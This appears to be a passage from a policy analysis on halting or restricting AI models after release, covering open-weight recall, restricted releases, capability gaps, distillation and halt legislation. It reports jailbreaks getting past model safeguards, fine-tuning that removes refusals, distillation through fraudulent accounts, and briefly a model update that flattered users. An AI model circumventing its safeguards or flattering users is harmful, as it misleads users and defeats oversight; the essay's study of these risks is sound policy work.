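The American government has considered banning Chinese open-weight models. On 20 July, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that officials had returned to the idea after the launch of Kimi K3, and noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, so a halt could still have kept them private when the report appeared. But only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have imposed one. An American ban would have applied to American companies and users, and Moonshot could still have published the weights.

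By mid-October the United States had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, finds that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to a foreign company, and was instead relying on measures such as limits on government purchases. Such limits can keep a model out of federal offices, where officials control what staff install, but they don't stop a hacker abroad from using it.

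### What researchers propose instead of recall

Because attempts to recall released models fail, research on open-weight risk focuses on what developers can do before release. The UK AI Security Institute considers it especially important to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data and to let auditors test the model with full access to its weights.

If a model has never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals will expose little information about how to do so. The institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective against malicious further training as adding protections afterwards, and did not significantly reduce the model's other abilities.

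However, Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. They find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and that it can remove many harmless documents. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so filtering out that skill would have defeated the purpose.

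A full-access audit measures the worst that people could do with a model, because the auditors can alter it as an attacker would. Ordinary question-and-answer tests show only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. A full-access audit of GLM-5.3 could have produced Anthropic's September result in August, when Z.AI could still have kept the weights private.

Researchers are also trying to make safety training harder to remove. The institute reports that people can undo current methods within minutes. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training will always defeat such protections, so they aim to make that training expensive. This could help against amateurs, but only until someone skilled publishes a version of the model with the protections removed.

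Better tracing would make takedowns more effective. Developers could mark a model's weights, or compare two models for signs that they share an origin, so that Hugging Face could find renamed copies of a halted model without relying on what uploaders declare. GitHub was able to remove 403 projects at once because it already knew they were linked. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that people can get round these methods with some effort, and thinks the main obstacle is getting platforms to adopt them.

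The most reliable option, which the institute also lists, is not to publish the weights of a high-risk model. But outside researchers can't examine a closed model as thoroughly, and its developer decides who may use it. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source software developers needed advanced defensive tools too, and presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos.

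## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release and the time until other models catch up

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. How much they could repair depended on how long other developers would take to build one.

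### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

Anthropic expected the partners to search their code for flaws, test finished programs from the outside and stage practice attacks on their own systems. It offered up to $100 million of free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic and many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the head start began before the announcement. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

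On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 earlier partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

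Even so, the list of 200 organisations covered at most about one in a thousand of those who would probably need the most advanced security tools. In the same announcement, Anthropic put that number in the hundreds of thousands, counting organisations, researchers and software maintainers.

Anthropic also said in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for releasing a model this capable to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, and outside researchers got past its safeguards within days. In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with a three-tier access programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join.

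A restricted release makes a halt easier. Anthropic knew who its 200 or so customers were, and few of them could have built products on a model they had received for security work. But even a small group can lose something important in a halt. The June suspension of Mythos 5, for example, took the model away from defenders.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In late June the US government asked OpenAI to start with a restricted release too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

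OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners were to get access and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving them "customer by customer". The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the restriction lasted 13 days.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had also called for a voluntary scheme, in which companies could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so it had reason to think that refusing would be risky.

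The company complied but objected to the process becoming the long-term default. It argued, in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Anthropic's list had the same drawback. A hospital that isn't on a list of 20 or 200 organisations has to defend itself with weaker tools until the general release.

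A delay before launch is much less disruptive than a halt after it, because nobody has built anything on the model yet. The delay also gives officials time to test the model while few people can misuse it. But 13 days is short compared with the weeks experts expected Anthropic to need to fix a single jailbreak in June.

### Why a halt on one model may not stop an ability

If a government had ordered Anthropic to delete Mythos Preview in May 2026, nobody could have used that model for an attack afterwards, but other developers were already close behind. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed a simulated attack that only Mythos Preview had completed in April.

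A government could also halt those closed models or require stronger safeguards on them, but it couldn't do either once an open-weight model with the same ability was available to download. The halt window for a dangerous ability therefore lasts at most until such a model appears. It may be shorter, for example if a closed rival has weak safeguards or somebody steals the weights.

This limit matters when the danger comes from an ability that many developers are trying to build into their models, such as great skill at understanding and changing code. It doesn't apply to faults peculiar to one model. For example, withdrawing the April 2025 update of GPT-4o stopped that update from flattering people, however good other models were.

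### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years.

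The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and that gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so any estimate of it depends on the date of the estimate.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached at its launch on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro must have outscored Fable 5, because no public closed model had reached 337 before Fable 5.1. So less than five months after the US government suspended Fable 5, anyone could download a model with a higher general score.

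Other general estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that the gap on its own index averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests may better indicate what a model can do on an unfamiliar task.

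For a halt prompted by hacking, the gap in hacking ability is more relevant than the gap in general scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could do to those that need ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

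AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where getting from a first foothold to complete control takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, so AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The index combines about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The Decoder reports a similar lag of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks.

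| Source | What the tests measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public and private tests | 4–6 and 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

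AISI's and Barry's figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. Raschka's figure may be lower than the others partly because it covers only closed models that the public could use, which excludes Mythos Preview. An official who learned of a dangerous ability from a restricted model would have more time than Raschka's figure, because they would learn of it before any public release.

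The calendar gap also doesn't measure differences in cost. AISI calculated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Open-weight models gain an ability later, but attackers can then use it more often for the same money.

### From April 2026 to a model anyone could download

Adding Barry's six to seven months to 7 April 2026 suggests that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. This extrapolation assumes that they would take as long to match it as they took to match earlier closed models.

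Open-weight models might have needed longer to catch up, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI found that its hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed six to seven months behind that trend, they would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until May or June 2027. AISI warned in July that its own estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

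Direct tests are better evidence than either date. AISI tested Mythos Preview on the simulated network in the spring, and the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). In July, AISI and CAISI ran the same simulation on Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were released, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

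| Model | When it appeared | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 |
| Most capable US models tested (closed) | By July 2026 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's average result was much closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's. But it completed the attack once in ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier than attacking a well-run company.

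Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. On a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 flaws on average.

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published around the end of August, came much closer to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the model, concludes that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside its restricted programme. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits for browser flaws in 410 attempts, a 12% success rate. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

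Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. By this measure, an open-weight model caught up in about five months, earlier than the extrapolated date. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived about three months later, though it was only one model.

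Barry's results are harder to reconcile with GLM-5.3 fully matching Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so it may be about as good as Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits but weaker on other tasks in Epoch AI's index. Its skill at writing exploits may matter more for a halt, because an attacker needs only one way into a network.

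In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already caught up enough to make restricting access pointless. Judging by Kimi K3's results a month later, that was too early, but the claim was much more accurate in September.

### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can catch up faster by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this with its own model, R1. A developer can also distill a competitor's model without seeing its weights, by sending it thousands of questions and training on the answers.

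In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single account might not look suspicious, because the average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic competes with these companies.

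Distillation can also begin within a day of a launch. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A halt on the third day, like the one on Fable 5, would have stopped the collection, but MiniMax would have kept the answers it had already saved. A halt may therefore have to come within a day or two to be effective against this kind of spread, even though the resulting model takes months to appear.

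A restricted release gives competitors far fewer chances to collect the model's answers. They would have to go through one of about 200 vetted organisations, whereas anyone with a payment card can open an ordinary account. Anthropic's ban on use from China did not keep out the 24,000 accounts, so banning some customers from a public model protects it much less than limiting access to approved customers.

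Safeguards may also limit what competitors learn. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and suggests that this might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than its general scores imply. If Claude refuses to write exploits, a model trained on its answers will have few exploits in its training data. But a model could also be weaker at hacking because its developer put less effort into that skill, so the gap is weak evidence of distillation.

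GLM-5.3 shows that restricting one model may do little to delay a competitor. Z.AI was not among the developers that Anthropic accused in February, and Mythos Preview was never sold publicly. Z.AI still produced a model with similar results on browser exploits within about five months. Z.AI may have learned from other companies' public models, but it could also have relied on its own training, which no restriction on Claude would have slowed.

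### Using the time or extending it

Helen Toner, who criticised the use of export controls against Anthropic in June, calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that society should focus on using these periods well, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. AISI's July analysis similarly treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

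Anthropic and its partners had a head start in using AI to write browser exploits from about March 2026, when they were already using Mythos Preview, to the end of August. They had it only because Anthropic didn't release the model to everyone. The restriction did little to delay Z.AI, but it kept the ability from most attackers while the partners fixed security flaws.

Some partners got more time than others. Apple and Microsoft had at least five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while the power and water companies that joined in June had about three. Organisations that were never partners had to rely on weaker public models, and on other companies to fix the software they used.

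Anthropic says that checking flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and repairing them now takes longer than finding them. Volunteer maintainers could need years to deal with ten thousand serious flaws found in a few weeks.

Repairs can also help attackers for a while, because open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it succeeded against six releases. To use an adaptation buffer well, a project therefore has to deliver fixes faster as well as write more of them.

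These difficulties are a reason to try to lengthen the buffer. Three more months would have doubled the time available to the water companies. Some ways of gaining time take little effort, such as closing fraudulent accounts or testing a model with a few partners before its launch. But developers have so far accepted only short delays. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for 13 days, each less than a tenth of the time an open-weight model took to approach Mythos Preview.

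Longer delays would require control over developers in several countries, including those that want to publish their weights. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares such control with nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Training a leading model also requires scarce computer chips, but copying published weights requires no scarce resource.

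Preparation also keeps its value if a delay fails, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. A restriction on one developer loses most of its effect when a competitor publishes a similar model. *GLM-5.3* cites Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, as saying that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI published the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open-weight models. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

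*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do, and Project Glasswing combined the two by withholding a model while its partners made repairs. Based on the evidence from 2026, a government could count on a few months to prepare and perhaps a few weeks of extra delay.

Whether the delay before other models catch up is long enough depends on how much time defenders need. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, so even a short delay helps. A water company may have to replace pump controllers that nobody has updated in ten years, which could take longer than the delay. Defences against a new biological weapon, such as a vaccine, could take longer still, so the case for restricting a model for as long as possible is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

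## Estimating how much time a halt has

Governments and developers have tried to halt AI models as early as a few hours and as late as four months after release. The table compares seven attempts.

| Case | Time from release to halt | Spread by then | Time to carry out | What stayed available | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 121 days | About 100 million monthly users worldwide two months earlier (estimate) | Unclear, but quick | GitHub Copilot, and ChatGPT through tools that bypass blocks | Programmers' output 6% lower in one study, no overall change in another |
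| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 4 days | 160 to 500 million users | About a day | The previous version | Small |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 3 days | About a fifth as many requests as Opus 4.8 on one gateway | Under 5 hours | Opus 4.8 and rivals | Small for most businesses, perhaps larger for cyber defenders |
| LLaMA, 2023 | 17 days after the leak | At least 403 linked projects on GitHub | About a day on GitHub | File-sharing copies | Unmeasured |
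| WizardLM 2, 2024 | A few hours | Several people had copies | Probably minutes | Copies that people uploaded again | Unmeasured |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy, 2025 | 10 days after R1's release | About 5 million downloads of R1 and its derivatives worldwide | Immediate effect on paper | The weights | Unmeasured |
| DeepSeek's app in South Korea, 2025 | 26 days after R1's release | At least 8 million such downloads | Unclear | The weights, the website and installed apps | Mostly fell on new users |

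Where the time is known, carrying out the halt took about a day or less. Most of the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so a government that wants faster halts would gain most by speeding up those steps.

The table probably makes responses look faster than they usually are, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed and acted on. Some users' emotional dependence on GPT-4o developed over months without any halt.

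### The share of harm a halt can still prevent

Suppose someone discovers a danger t days after a model's release, and deciding on a halt and carrying it out take another d days. On day T, other models with the same dangerous ability become available, and stopping this one no longer helps. The share of harm the halt can prevent is the harm expected between day t + d and day T, divided by all the harm expected between release and day T.

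If harm is proportional to use, and use is the same every day, the share is

1 − (t + d)/T

New models usually gain users after release. If use rises in a straight line from zero, a graph of it forms a triangle, and the total up to any day grows with the square of the time. The share is then

1 − ((t + d)/T)²

Suppose T = 180 days, which is within the range of recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. An official learns of a danger on day 20, and the halt takes effect on day 30. The halt can still prevent 83% of the harm if use is steady and 97% if use is rising. If it takes effect on day 90, it can prevent 50% of the harm if use is steady and 75% if use is rising.

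A model's use can also fall after launch as newer models replace it. The table's last column assumes that use starts at its peak and halves every six weeks, as on Vercel's gateway.

| Day the halt takes effect (T = 180) | Steady use | Use rising from zero | Use halving every six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 30 | 83% | 97% | 59% |
| 90 | 50% | 75% | 18% |
| 150 | 17% | 31% | 3% |

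These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast for any model. They depend heavily on T, which nobody knows in advance. If rivals caught up in 90 days, a halt on day 30 could prevent 67% of the harm with steady use and 89% with rising use, while a halt on day 90 could prevent none.

The pattern of use also determines how much a day's delay matters. With steady use and T = 180, each day of delay reduces the share of total harm that a halt can prevent by 0.56 percentage points, whenever it comes. With rising use, a day's delay reduces that share by about 0.19 points around day 30 and 0.93 around day 150. If a new model's use is rising and harm follows use, a regulator who waits a few early days for better evidence therefore lets relatively little harm through.

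### Where the formula breaks down

T may be close to zero, as Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 and other models suggested it was for the jailbreak Amazon found in Fable 5. When T is less than t + d, the formula gives a negative number, so the halt prevents none of the harm. But each ability has its own T. Fable 5 may have had more dangerous abilities that rivals would have needed months to match, and a halt could still have prevented harm from those.

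For models with open weights, the formula overstates how much harm a halt can prevent because it assumes that all use stops. A rough correction is to multiply the result by the share of harm that comes through channels the halt can close. If 60% of the harm would come from privately held copies, a halt on day 30 could prevent only 33% of the total harm instead of 83%. A halt would prevent none of the harm from an attack by a skilled team that saved the weights on the first day.

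The formula fits a single early catastrophe even worse. If one group uses a model to shut down a city's water supply on day 2, a halt on day 3 can't prevent any of that harm, although the formula gives 98%. If nothing has happened by day 30, a halt can still prevent the entire attack. An official deciding on day 30 therefore needs an estimate of the harm still to come, not the share that has already passed. The remaining harm could be enormous even if it is a small share of the total.

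The formula also overstates the effect of a halt when the developer could repair the flaw without one. If Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's classifier just as quickly while the model stayed in service, the suspension prevented only 18 days of exposure, or 10% of the total over 180 days of steady use.

### Whether fast spread makes a halt urgent

Halting quickly matters most when a model's use doubles in less time than a halt takes. During a delay of d days, use grows by a factor of 2^(d/D), where D is the doubling time in days. An 18-day delay during ChatGPT's first two months, when D was about nine days, would have let its user numbers quadruple, while the same delay in autumn 2026 would have let them grow by only 5%.

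Fast growth is also a reason to hurry, because a halt is more disruptive once customers depend on the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, notes that shutting down or altering a model also makes it harder for researchers to repeat earlier experiments.

Governments are also becoming dependent on AI models. According to Just Security, a US national security memorandum from June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on for their missions. A developer whose contract includes this condition might be unable to halt a model everywhere on its own.

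Adoption figures are a poor measure of dependence. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of when companies should adopt AI, finds that deployment doesn't show whether a company has made a sound commitment. A company with many small trials may be learning skills that it can use with any model, while one with a large deployment may have tied itself too early to software that can't incorporate the next model. The two companies could send a model the same number of requests and lose very different amounts when it is halted.

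How fast a model spreads doesn't measure how dangerous it is, and this is the strongest reason not to treat speed as urgency. The text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets more than seven million downloads a day but would be of little help in attacking a hospital. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had only about 50 corporate users when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to 120. The government worried about what the model could do, and because there were so few users, officials could still influence who got it next.

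A slow start can also be misleading. If an open-weight model has only 25,000 downloads in its first week, its developer has probably already lost any chance of recalling every copy. A fast-growing model, however, may still have most of its use ahead of it after millions of people have tried it, in which case it isn't too late to act.

The speed of a model's spread is therefore most useful after someone has judged how dangerous the model is. It helps determine how many days officials can gather evidence before the harm from delay outweighs the value of the evidence.

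### Acting on thin evidence or waiting

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argues for taking a dangerous model down first and debating the decision afterwards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he distinguishes AI from ordinary workplace or chemical hazards, where officials can weigh harms against benefits. Some mistakes with the most capable AI, including a loss of human control, might be impossible to undo.

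Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order against Fable 5 a significant step towards politicised and centralised control of advanced computing, according to Just Security. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" that the government would cut off close allies while loosening controls on chip exports to China.

Thierer's concern is stronger when the public can't check the government's reasons. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of orders to halt AI systems, notes that officials pointed to a demonstrated jailbreak but disclosed no specific national-security finding. President Trump's June executive order also didn't settle who could order a halt. A government that can act on secret evidence and without clear authority could use that power against a company it dislikes.

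Two recent economic models clarify the choice, though both concern developing more capable AI rather than withdrawing a released model. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology by using it and by waiting. Using it may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends a limit on the speed of development that adapts as people learn.

*Technology Speed Limits* argues that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature. More powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm, and building them had taught researchers a great deal. This is fair evidence that waiting to pause can be valuable, but it can't show how large the risk was in 2023, because a dangerous decision can still turn out well.

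*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) asks whether a developer should pause for safety research early or late. Stronger models can make later research more productive, and early knowledge can lose value as models change. If half of that knowledge survives each unit of progress in ability, only a quarter survives two units. But postponing the research leaves people unprotected in the meantime. An early pause is best when research is equally productive at any time and the knowledge keeps its full value.

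The model calculates the safety gained from a halt as the future danger that the research removes minus the danger people face during the research. When a developer halts a closed AI system to study a flaw, the danger during the study is close to zero because the public has no access. But if the weights are already public, people stay exposed while researchers work, so a halt improves safety much less.

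Whether to wait before halting can depend on how much harm is at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that a reported flaw has a 10% chance of being serious and a one-week halt would cost users $20 million. If a serious flaw would cause $1 billion of harm spread evenly over 180 days, waiting a week would cost 10% of $39 million on average, or $3.9 million, which is less than the cost of the halt. If the flaw would cause $100 billion of harm over the same period, waiting would cost $390 million on average, and an immediate halt is clearly better. The two options cost the same when the total harm is about $5 billion.

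Thin evidence can therefore justify a short halt when the possible harm is very large, as Mowshowitz argues. Thierer's caution makes more sense for moderate harms that build up gradually. The calculation leaves out some of the harm a mistaken halt could do, such as lost trust among allies, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe very precisely. It also assumes that a week of study would settle the matter. If officials would learn nothing more in that week, they should decide now.

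### Moving the checks before release

A check that finds a flaw before release can prevent all the harm the model would have caused. In the example with steady use over 180 days, finding the flaw before launch instead of stopping the model on day 30 prevents the remaining 17% of the harm. The difference is much larger for open-weight models, because before release the developer still has the only copy.

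Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for such checks two days before the order against Fable 5. He wanted independent experts to test models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* quotes him as saying the government should be able to block a model if these tests show it is too risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

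The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), would cover only large developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on ability might then make more sense.

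The American government has so far relied on voluntary checks, and the June executive order allows up to 30 days for them. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that earlier drafts specified 90 days and that the final order rejects mandatory licensing or approval.

Thirty days is long enough to repeat a known jailbreak or run a standard set of hacking tests, but it may be too short to discover how millions of people will use a model. Testing before release reduces the number of emergencies, though it also delays the model's benefits. No length of testing would reveal every misuse, so governments still need a way to stop models after release.

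The main AI safety bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, combines the two. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, who would report at least every six months. Six months is as long as the 180-day window in the example, so a routine report could come too late to help. The bill partly solves this by requiring evaluators to report within seven days when new information overturns an earlier assessment.

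### Whether the government should have to convince a court first

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce halt a model without first going to court. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the model would have to pose a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Privacy violations like those that worried Italy's regulator would not qualify, nor would ordinary flattery by a chatbot.

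The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. The bill's text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out what happens next:

- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
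- The secretary has 30 days to decide after receiving that request.
- The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest, unless a final order replaces it.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

Anthropic's alternative became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent danger. The thresholds for deaths and damage are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

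Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, the public and users, such as a hospital that loses its software. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available, such as attackers using it to shut down a hospital.

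Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the need for a court in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, and agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic promised to revise the draft's limits on state laws and said it was open to discussing the standard for blocking a model.

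Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law supports his position, because it lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He agrees that developers need protection from abuse, but wants the court challenge to come soon after the halt.

The delay from a court case would matter more for some dangers than for others. In the steady example with T = 180, a ten-day case would reduce the share of harm that a halt could prevent by 5.6 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection against a government that misuses its power. But a ten-day delay could be disastrous if attackers were already using the model, or if its developer was about to publish the weights.

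The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until the government issued a final one, unless the claim was that the law itself was unconstitutional. The government could keep a model offline for up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5's suspension, before a judge considered the evidence. A halt that took effect at once but needed a court's approval within a few days would avoid most of the harm from delay and still protect developers. Neither bill sets up such a halt, though Cimino and Mowshowitz both point to a law with a similar mechanism.

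Substitution would also affect what the government had to prove. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's help in making a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic could have cited its tests of Kimi K2.7 under that rule, and the secretary would have had to show that Fable 5 offered attackers more than Kimi K2.7 did.

A halt order under the bill would apply to modified versions of a model, including quantised and merged ones, and to later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone doesn't seem to fall into any of these groups, and would also be hard to find.

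Neither proposal would help if the developer couldn't carry out the order. A separate bill from Rep. Lieu, a Democrat, would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model, suspend accounts and cut off users. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day.

### What a regulator needs to know within 72 hours

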